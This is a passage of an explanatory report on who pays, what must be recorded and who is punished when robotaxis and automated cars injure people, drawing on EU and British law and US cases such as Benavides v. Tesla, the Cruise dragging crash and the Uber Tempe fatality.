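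#### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect at any time from the product's release until the manufacturer gave up control over it. A company that simply failed to find a bug does not meet this test.

Machine learning makes this defence harder to apply. Engineers may be unable to predict that a system will misread a particular reflection, but they know that such systems sometimes misread unusual scenes. The defence could often succeed if courts ask whether anyone could have discovered the specific error, but it will rarely succeed if they ask whether anyone could have discovered the general weakness. The second reading seems closer to the directive's purpose, because the first would excuse manufacturers for unpredictability they chose to build in.

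The directive lets member states depart from the defence in some circumstances. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. Finland and Sweden have also proposed easing the conditions for the presumption about complex products, and the courts may have to decide whether the directive permits that.

#### Which countries are ready?

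All 27 member states were supposed to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's survey in late summer found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany has since finished too, passing its law on 8 October and publishing it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. As of 4 December, Austria had a draft but no government bill before parliament.

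At least four countries are therefore ready, and probably a few more, since Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to adopt their laws in the autumn. In a country that misses the deadline, Anna could not enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

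The revised EU Product Liability Directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so most cars on European roads will stay under the old rules for years. According to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a later substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new rules. Courts will have to decide how much new driving software counts as a substantial change.

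### The AI Liability Directive that never passed

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law for victims who claim that someone was careless. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, courts could have requested evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, would have presumed that a defendant's fault caused the harm. Victims would still have had to establish the fault.

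The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement (Kroet, 2025, *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen argued that the directive would have led to different rules in different countries (IPWatchdog, 2025, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*). This objection is odd because without a directive, countries keep the different rules they already have. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

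Some observers suspected American pressure, because the announcement came soon after US vice-president JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) accepts that this may have influenced the decision, but says the proposal already had poor prospects. One of the European Parliament's committees had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the Parliament's history of the file, *AI liability directive*.

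The withdrawal makes little difference to Anna in Germany, where the keeper must pay anyway. It matters more for machines that no strict liability rule covers. Suppose a hospital's delivery robot knocks over a visitor because the staff ignored the manufacturer's instructions. The robot is not defective, so the visitor must prove the hospital's carelessness under national law. The new product rules also exclude some losses. For example, a business whose equipment a robot destroys has no claim under them.

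Members of the European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act mainly regulates how companies build and use AI systems and gives injured people no right to compensation. A better reply is that the new product liability rules already cover most physical injuries from defective machines, and that legislators should see how those rules work before adding more.

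### The United States: carelessness or defect

In the United States, state law governs most injury claims, and no general rule makes a driverless car's insurer pay first. An injured person's own health insurer might cover their treatment and then seek repayment from any compensation they win.

Anna could sue the taxi firm for negligence, perhaps for sending out a car with a dirty sensor. Her claim against the manufacturer would probably allege a design defect. In many states she would need to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the accident, such as software that slowed the car when reflections interfered with its cameras. American courts give claimants wide access to a company's documents, but the experts needed to analyse them may cost more than she could recover for a broken leg, so she would probably settle. Some American scholars would avoid this problem by holding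 the company liable whenever its car drives worse than a careful person would.

Some courts let claimants rely on a presumption of defect, as the EU directive does. *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (Rabb, 2026) describes a Florida appeals court decision that kept such a presumption and upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded. The case did not involve automated driving.

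### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known American verdict about driving automation concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged. He dropped a phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

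The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective, that Tesla had oversold it, and that drivers could use it on roads for which Tesla had not designed it. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot was on the accelerator. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, and Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

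In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share of the compensatory damages as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies full losses of about $59 million and $70 million.

| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
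|---|---|---|
| Benavides's estate | about $59m | $19.5m |
| Angulo | $70m | $23.1m |
| Total compensatory damages | about $129m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages | | $200m |
| Tesla's total | | about $243m |

Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share of compensatory damages, so Tesla did not owe the other $86 million. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person does not fall because someone else also contributed to the harm. On the same findings, Tesla would owe all the compensatory damages and could then try to recover part of them from the driver. It would not owe punitive damages, which the directive does not provide for.

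In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused Tesla's request to set the verdict aside. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In a brief announced in July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce urged the court not to create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry (*Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation, argued that Tesla's conduct was not bad enough to deserve punishment. The appeal still appears to be pending.

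The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). If the court counts only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the limit would be about $128 million, which would cut Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. If it counts the full loss, the limit would be about $387 million, so the $200 million punitive award would stand.

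Even if the verdict survives, it will be a poor guide to how juries would treat a robotaxi crash. The jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to McGee, who had a duty to watch the road. With no human driver to share the blame, a company could bear much more of it.

### Robotaxi claims and manufacturers' promises

Injury claims against robotaxi companies have been rare. The Swiss Re study found 2 bodily injury claims against Waymo in 25 million miles, though the number has presumably grown with the fleet. Companies also have reasons to settle. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to a pedestrian one of its cars dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023, after a human driver had hit the pedestrian and fled. A settlement can compensate a victim well, but it gives later courts no ruling to follow.

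Some injuries do not involve a driving error in the usual sense. In June 2025 Jenifer Hanki, a San Francisco cyclist, sued Waymo after a passenger getting out of one of its cars opened a door in her path. She alleged that the car had stopped where it should not have and that its system for warning passengers about approaching cyclists had failed. A taxi driver could have refused to stop there or told the passenger to wait. It seems fair that robotaxi companies should take over these duties if they remove the driver.

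A few manufacturers have promised to pay before any court orders them to. In 2015 Volvo said it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. In July 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD promised to cover losses from its automated parking system in China, so that owners would not have to claim on their own insurance. Such promises suggest that a company trusts its product, but they usually apply only under conditions the company chooses, and they are made mainly to customers. Anna, who never bought anything from the manufacturer, might be unable to enforce one.

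### Who ought to pay?

Economists often want whoever can prevent an injury most cheaply to pay for it. Suppose a software fix would cost $2 million a year and prevent 50 injuries worth $100,000 each. If only one victim in five can prove carelessness, the company expects to pay $1 million in damages without the fix, so it saves money by leaving the software alone. If every victim recovers compensation, it expects to pay $5 million, and the fix saves it money. This is a strong argument for making the company that controls the software strictly liable. But a taxi firm can also prevent accidents by cleaning the sensors, and a pedestrian can by looking before crossing, so the law needs some way of dividing the cost afterwards.

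A second argument appeals to fairness. The taxi firm and the manufacturer make money by exposing Anna to a risk, so they should pay if she is injured, even if nobody could have prevented the injury. Most people probably find this convincing, but profit is an awkward way to decide who pays, because a robotaxi company that loses money should not owe her less. Companies will also pass some of the cost to passengers through fares, which seems reasonable because passengers benefit too.

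Others would spread the cost across society through insurance. New Zealand goes furthest. Its public scheme covers accidental injuries regardless of fault and bars most lawsuits over them. Anna would get help quickly under such a scheme, whereas the Benavides family waited more than six years for a verdict and still faces an appeal. The weakness is that a careless manufacturer may pay no more than a careful one.

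Under the British approach, the insurer pays the injured person first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. This combines the advantages of insurance and prevention, provided that insurers actually do so when a car is unsafe. If recovery is too expensive, the incentive to make cars safer will have to come less directly, from higher premiums for dangerous models. Making the car a legal person would not help the injured person unless somebody also gave the car money. An insurer-first rule with strong rights of recovery seems the best of these options, because the injured person does not have to wait while companies argue about software.

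### Would strict liability delay safer machines?

Industry groups warn that heavier liability will discourage innovation. BDI (2026), the main German industry federation, says the new product liability rules disadvantage industry and risk abusive claims. It wants courts to interpret the rules narrowly. If driverless cars prevent injuries, rules that keep them off the road could hurt more people than they compensate.

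The strength of this objection depends on what share of injuries human drivers pay for. Suppose human drivers would injure *h* people over some distance and pay for a share *s* of those injuries, while a driverless fleet would injure *m* people over the same distance and pay for all of them. If the average payment is the same, the fleet's bill is lower whenever *m*/*h* is less than *s*. Using the figures in the previous section, *m*/*h* for Waymo is 183/1,024, or about 0.18, so its bill would be lower if human drivers paid for more than 18 per cent of the injuries. This calculation overstates what Waymo would pay, because the 183 crashes include some that other drivers caused.

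If a machine is only 10 per cent safer than human drivers, strict liability for its injuries would cost more than the drivers' liability does, unless drivers paid for more than 90 per cent of the injuries they caused. Strict liability could therefore delay machines that are slightly safer, which on some assumptions would lead to more deaths. Germany addresses this by holding the keepers of all cars strictly liable, so that even a small improvement in safety saves money.

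The calculation changes if courts award more against companies than against ordinary drivers. If Waymo's average payment were six times as high as a driver's, Waymo would pay more than human drivers would even if those drivers paid for every injury. Large awards such as the one against Tesla could therefore discourage a safe company. But most of that award was punitive, and punitive damages depend on a finding of serious misconduct, which strict liability does not require. Legislators who fear delay could limit punitive damages and still guarantee full compensation to people like Anna.

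## What must be recorded and disclosed after an accident?

Liability rules only help an injured person who can prove what happened. In Britain, Anna has to show that the robotaxi was driving itself when it hit her, and under the EU directive she may have to show what its software got wrong. The company usually holds that evidence. In the Benavides case, Tesla said it could not find data the car had sent it after the crash, until an expert for the plaintiffs recovered a copy from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding anything.

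Regulators also need this evidence, because a software error, unlike one human driver's mistake, may be present in every car in the fleet.

### Crash recorders and driving-mode logs

An event data recorder stores a few seconds of data around a crash, such as the car's speed, its braking and whether the airbags fired. Every new car sold in the EU has needed one since July 2024. Engineers designed these recorders with human drivers in mind, so the data may not show whether a person or a computer was driving.

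The UN rules for Level 3 motorway systems therefore also require a log of whether the system or the user was driving. It records the time whenever the system switches on or off, prompts the user to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. Suppose a Level 3 car hits a stationary lorry at 14:03:20. The crash recorder shows that the car did not brake. The log shows that the system prompted the user to take over at 14:03:14 and was still on at impact. A court would then know that the user had six seconds to respond, but would still have to decide whether that was enough.

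Germany requires more. A Level 3 car must store the time and its position whenever control passes between the user and the system. It keeps these data for six months, or three years if the car was in an accident. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must store thirteen kinds of data, including software status, weather, speed and any commands sent from outside. This duty covers near misses as well as accidents. Injured people can demand whatever data they need for their claims.

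Germany's regulation on driverless vehicles, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), also requires manufacturers to give the federal motor authority access to software and algorithms on request. The authority must revoke a vehicle's operating permit if the manufacturer withheld data essential to the approval decision.

### Crash reporting in the United States

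Since 2021, American companies have had to report certain crashes to NHTSA under a Standing General Order, which covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A company must report a crash within five days if its system was on at any time in the 30 seconds beforehand and one of these things happened:

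- someone died or went to hospital
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- an airbag fired
- a vehicle needed towing (automated driving systems only)

Under the previous version, companies had one day to report and had to send an update on the tenth day. They must also file monthly reports of less serious crashes involving automated driving systems. Since 2025, they have been allowed to omit most of these crashes if another vehicle hit theirs and the damage was $1,000 or less.

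The 30-second rule makes the published reports easy to misread. A reported crash may involve a system that the driver switched off 20 seconds earlier, and even a failed attempt to switch a system on counts as "engaged".

The written narrative could clear this up, but it is one of three items that companies may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, along with the software version and whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash that killed Phillip Eastman. Tesla's published data confirm that driver assistance was engaged, but Tesla redacted the rest of its account. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla did the same after two fatal crashes in which its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla does not redact every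 narrative. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* summarises a report of a robotaxi that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 miles per hour.

NHTSA kept the order unchanged in *Agency Information Collection Activities*, a notice published in May 2026. It rejected requests for independent verification of the reports, which it said would delay them and add to companies' work. It also declined to collect fleets' total mileage, because the order is an early-warning system and not a way to compare companies. But without mileage, nobody can tell whether 20 crashes is a good or bad record. Waymo's safety comparison was possible only because the company publishes its own mileage.

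The current order expires in April 2028. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, but has not yet done so.

### The Cruise crash

The order's most serious test so far came under its 2023 version. On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi hit her at about 19 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. Almost immediately it moved off to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

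Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering firm Exponent. Quinn Emanuel found that an engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning, and that more than 100 employees knew about it before the company briefed officials later that day. But senior staff were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and wanted to show that the Nissan had hit the woman first.

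They planned to play officials a 45-second video that included the dragging, and to let it "speak for itself". The results varied.

| Audience | What Cruise showed or told them |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A clip that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman |
| NHTSA | A video that failed before the dragging, then a full copy the same day |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Disputed: Cruise staff said they played the full video, but the DMV said it saw only part |
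| California Public Utilities Commission | No video on the first day; Cruise staff said the commission declined to watch it |
| City transport, police and fire officials | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise staff |

Cruise told the public that it had proactively shared information, including the full video, with all three regulators, but Quinn Emanuel could not establish for certain which video the DMV had seen.

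According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports both left out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian, although the form asked for details of what happened after the crash. Cruise first reported the dragging on 3 November, a month after the accident.

By then the DMV had suspended Cruise's driverless permit, and the company had halted driverless operations nationwide. It then recalled all 950 of its cars (Fortune, 2024). The utilities commission fined Cruise $112,500 (SFist, 2024), and NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting. In November 2024 Cruise agreed to pay another $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge. The three payments total about $2.1 million, far less than the settlement Cruise reportedly paid the injured woman.

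Cruise never resumed driverless passenger service. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition. The crash badly damaged the business but was probably not the only reason for the decision.

### What the case established about candour

In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence so far did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead those regulators. Ten months later, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

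Cruise's admission deserves more weight than Quinn Emanuel's findings on the question of the company's intent. The law firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, had not interviewed the regulators and called its findings provisional. But Cruise made the admission in a deal that let it avoid prosecution if it met certain conditions, so no court tested the evidence, and the deal does not identify which employees meant to deceive NHTSA. Cruise also did not hide the video from the agency, which had a copy before the first written report arrived.

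The case shows that regulators need an honest account of what a recording contains, even when the company hands over the recording itself. It also shows why it helps to have more than one source. The DMV said it learned of the dragging from another agency. If NHTSA relied only on companies' narratives, an omission like Cruise's could go unnoticed.

Information also got lost inside the company. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that remote-assistance contractors in Arizona seemed to know about the dragging almost at once, while Cruise's crisis team had to work it out the next morning. Under the current order, a company is on notice of a crash as soon as it receives information from any source, so it should find it harder to use such a gap as an excuse.

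### Independent investigators

Under the new UN regulation, authorities still learn about incidents largely from manufacturers. Britain plans to add independent inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised self-driving vehicles. They will seek to establish what went wrong and reduce future risks, not to assign blame. Ministers have not yet authorised any vehicles, so the inspectors will have little to investigate until they do.

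Aviation and rail investigators work in much the same way, on the theory that people speak more openly when their words won't help build a case against them. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which also investigates some road crashes, cannot impose fines, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. These limits help people speak openly but may not help Anna, who would still need access to the underlying data to get evidence she can use in court.

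In the Cruise case, independent inspectors with access to the car's data could have described the dragging publicly without depending on the company's account. They would also have been better able to question the regulators and the contractors than a law firm hired by Cruise.

### The ethical black box

Most robots outside transport have no equivalent of a crash recorder. In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed giving every robot an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record what the robot sensed and did, along with relevant parts of its internal state, to help investigators find out why the robot had behaved as it did.

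If a hospital delivery robot knocks over a visitor, its black box might show that it detected the visitor and tried to pass 20 centimetres away because a member of staff had reduced its safety distance. That would suggest the hospital was responsible. If the robot never detected the visitor, investigators would look at the sensors and the manufacturer. Without a record, the hospital and the manufacturer could each blame the other.

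Winfield also led the work on IEEE 7001, a voluntary engineering standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The standard defines transparency as giving a particular person honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form they can understand. It sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. A system can be transparent to some of these groups but not others. For example, a robot might be able to answer a user who asks "why did you just do that?" but lack the detailed logs an investigator needs.

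### From a log to an explanation

A log of the Cruise crash shows that the car stopped and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. Exponent had to do much more work to explain why. The car's system had lost track of the woman and wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Its rules required it to pull over after a side impact, but to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the system classified the spot as unsuitable for stopping.

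Even with that record, experts disagreed about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have avoided the woman, and that the robotaxi might not have been able to either. Koopman replied that, by Exponent's calculations, braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented the collision. She was then about 21.5 feet ahead. At 18.4 miles per hour, a car braking very hard on a dry road stops in roughly 14 feet, which leaves about a quarter of a second to react, too little for a person but perhaps enough for a computer.

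Koopman also noted that the car had earlier accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while the woman was crossing its lane, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. California law requires drivers to slow down for people on crossings. So the explanation of the accident depends partly on how far back the investigator looks, and on whether they compare the car with a human driver or a better machine.

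Engineers can record that a machine learning model predicted the wrong path for a pedestrian without knowing why. They can replay the data with one detail changed, such as the pedestrian's clothing, to see whether the prediction changes. This gives better evidence than asking the system to explain its behaviour, since a plausible explanation may not match the computation that produced the behaviour.

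The British draft safety principles do not require explainability. The Department for Transport considered including it but decided it was "best dealt with elsewhere", because the principles mainly guide authorisation. Other parts of the framework will cover data sharing and investigations. This division is reasonable because a car can drive well even if nobody can explain each of its decisions. But the department does not say where it will deal with explainability, although it does say this for cyber security. Explanations also matter before authorisation, since an examiner who knows why a car passed a test can better judge how it will cope with situations the test did not cover.

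### Trade secrets and privacy

Companies have a legitimate interest in keeping source code and designs from competitors, but a much weaker case for hiding what a car did on a public road. NHTSA treats most crash facts as non-confidential because similar information is widely available from the police, so it is odd that the narrative can be confidential. Tesla's secrecy extends beyond crashes. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's answers to 21 NHTSA questions about its new Cybercab contains no information.

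Different people can have different levels of access. Regulators could inspect the software, as in Germany, and injured people could get the data relevant to their claims, by court order if necessary. The public could see a plain account of each serious crash, along with the fleet's mileage. A company could ask to remove specific technical details but would have to justify each removal.

Privacy is a stronger reason for restricting access, because recordings can show injured people and passers-by who never agreed to be recorded, and location logs can reveal where passengers live. EU law therefore bars event data recorders from storing information that identifies the car or its owner. A driving-mode log cannot be as anonymous, because a court has to link it to a particular car. Limits on who may see the log and how long anyone may keep it protect privacy better in that case.

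Protecting a victim's privacy can also serve the company's interests. According to people Quinn Emanuel interviewed, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wanted to give the media only four seconds of footage, to avoid showing the woman's injuries. Those four seconds would also have shown only the human driver's part in the accident. Her privacy was a good reason not to publish the full video, but Cruise could have described the dragging in words.

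## Who is punished or fined when no human was driving?

After a robotaxi breaks Anna's leg, compensation and crash records may help her, but neither punishes anyone. A human driver who hit her through bad driving might lose their licence or, in a serious case, go to prison. When software was driving, a prosecutor has to look for someone else to charge and may find no one.

### Why criminal law fits badly

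Serious crimes usually require either a guilty mind, such as an intention to hurt someone or awareness of a serious risk, or gross carelessness, which is far worse than an ordinary mistake. The prosecutor must prove one of these against a particular defendant beyond reasonable doubt. Dozens of people may have shaped the way a robotaxi turns at a wet junction, including the engineers who chose its training data and the managers who approved its release. Each of them may have acted reasonably on what they knew. Even if one was careless, the prosecutor may be unable to prove that the carelessness caused the crash.

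Driving offences are written for human drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because the car had no driver.

Courts could treat it as negligent merely to expose the public to a machine whose behaviour is hard to predict. Gless and Whalen-Bridge think this might be reasonable when such machines first reach the market, but not in the long run. They also think courts should consider a machine's benefits to society when deciding how much care its programmers owed, so that fear of prosecution does not hold back useful products. This is a good reason not to prosecute people for building a car that drives better than humans but still sometimes crashes. A company that skips a cheap safety measure has little claim to the same leniency, because the public could have had the benefits with the measure in place.

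### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was in control, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if it failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) summarised its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The table below shortens the timeline in its full report, which comes from the car's data.

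| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | Vasquez looked down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | The car was travelling at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | The system predicted that the object would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, then alternately unknown object and vehicle | The system predicted no collision |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | The system still predicted no collision |
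| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | The system planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | The system recognised an emergency but held off braking for one second |
| 1 | Bicycle | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alert sounded and the system planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | Vasquez began to steer; the car was travelling at 39 mph |

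The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software did not correctly predict her path. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. According to the NTSB, it never classified her as a pedestrian because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

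Uber had also limited how hard the system could brake. Within those limits, a car travelling at about 45 miles per hour needs roughly 140 feet to stop, so the system would have had to start braking a little over two seconds before impact. It recognised the emergency too late for that. It could still have reduced the force of the collision, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an impact.

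Uber also chose the one-second pause deliberately, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. It relied on the safety driver to deal with real emergencies, yet the system gave Vasquez no warning when the pause began. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted a system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians, but it was switched off during Uber's tests. After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake even when it could only soften a collision.

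Vasquez had looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving during the trip. Phone records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers said the programme was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at work messages on another phone. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)).

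Uber faced no charge. In 2019 a county attorney who reviewed the case found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Fortune, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to watch the road. But it also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its safety drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention when automation seems to work. Her lawyer pointed out that Uber had put her in the car without a second employee, and argued that a crash was only a matter of time.

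It is fair to hold Vasquez partly responsible, because watching the road was her job. But her carelessness was much easier to prosecute than Uber's. She had one clear duty, and a camera filmed her neglecting it, whereas Uber's failings came from many decisions by many people. The outcome resembles what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a wider failure.

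### Gardena, 2019, and later prosecutions

On 29 December 2019 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, at 74 miles per hour, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) wrote that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system.

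Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so Aziz Riad was legally driving the whole time and prosecutors could use an ordinary charge. Tesla was not a defendant. Riad pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt. He could have received more than seven years in prison. According to CarAdvice's *US driver in Tesla 'Autopilot' crash which killed two motorists avoids jail*, he instead received two years of probation with house arrest, community service and a hospital and morgue programme. A judge later ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution (Fortune, 2023).

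Carrier Management (2023) reported that experts saw the charges as a warning to people who rely too heavily on such systems. Other prosecutions followed. In 2024, for example, Pennsylvania authorities charged a driver they accused of being drunk when a Ford using a hands-free Level 2 system killed two people in Philadelphia.

Like the Benavides verdict, these cases give little guidance about driverless taxis, because someone in the driver's seat had a duty to watch the road. Cruise faced a criminal charge for its false report, not for how its car drove.

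### Britain's answer

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 divides the driver's legal duties among several parties.

Before a minister authorises a vehicle, a company must agree to take responsibility for it. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. The company must have a good reputation and enough money, and must keep the vehicle driving safely and legally for as long as it is authorised. If the car runs a red light while driving itself, the authorities deal with the company.

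Some authorised cars will have a user-in-charge, who is immune for how the car drives itself but not for offences such as being drunk behind the wheel. Other cars, like the robotaxi that hit Anna, will have nobody in charge. A licensed operator must oversee each of their journeys and deal with problems such as breakdowns. Using a car with neither a driver nor a licensed operator becomes an offence.

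| Who | What they answer for | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| User-in-charge | Being fit to drive, insurance and taking over when asked | A minister must authorise a vehicle |
| Authorised company | How the car drives itself | The safety principles must take effect |
| Licensed operator | Overseeing journeys with nobody in charge | Regulations must set up the licensing scheme |
| Managers responsible for safety information | False or missing information | This part of the Act must come into force |

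Most failures by a company will lead to regulatory penalties, not prosecution. Ministers will be able to order improvements, demand redress for people the company has harmed, impose fines, and suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Regulations must set the maximum fine.

The main criminal offences a company can commit under the Act are giving the government false safety information and withholding safety information it should have provided. The individual the company nominates to answer for that information can be guilty too, as can senior managers who knowingly go along with the offence. The penalties are heavier if the information concerned a danger that later killed or seriously injured someone.

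This approach makes a crime much easier to prove, because prosecutors have to show only what the company knew and what it told the government, not which engineer caused a car to misread a wet road. But an honest company could release a badly designed car without committing any of these offences. General criminal law, including corporate manslaughter, still applies to it.

None of this would have protected Vasquez, because her car was a prototype under test, and safety drivers in such cars remain responsible for the driving.

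The user-in-charge immunity is not yet in effect either, and the pilot services now running under permits do not change that.

### Traffic tickets without a driver

Driverless cars commit minor traffic offences far more often than they cause deaths. China's draft traffic law would require the manufacturer or importer to handle these offences. California lets police send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" under a 2024 statute, which the state's DMV implemented with new rules in April 2026.

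These notices begin on 1 July 2026, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026). An officer who sees a violation leaves the notice in the car, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to send it to the DMV. If the car put someone in clear danger, the officer can ask for priority review, which shortens the deadline to 24 hours. The DMV can then ask for video and data on the car's speed, steering and braking.

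But the notice carries no set penalty. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for legislators, contrasts this with an ordinary ticket, for which a human driver pays a fine and can eventually lose their licence. The police also do not have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV may never learn of a notice that the company fails to pass on. That is a strange gap to leave after Cruise's false report, and requiring the police to send copies would close it with little extra work.

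A 2017 Texas statute made the owner of the driving system the car's operator under traffic law, so the police had someone to cite, but the state did not require a permit. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reports that new regulations will require licensing, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Licensing may matter more than individual tickets, because the state could revoke the license of a company that keeps breaking the rules.

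### School buses in Austin

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In late 2025, bus cameras in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars driving past stopped buses. The school district had counted 19 violations by early December, including one while a pupil was still in the road. It asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children were arriving or leaving, and Waymo declined.

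Waymo updated its software and in December 2025 filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles. This kind of recall corrects software without taking the cars off the road. The district recorded further violations after the update, and federal investigators opened inquiries, though no child was hurt.

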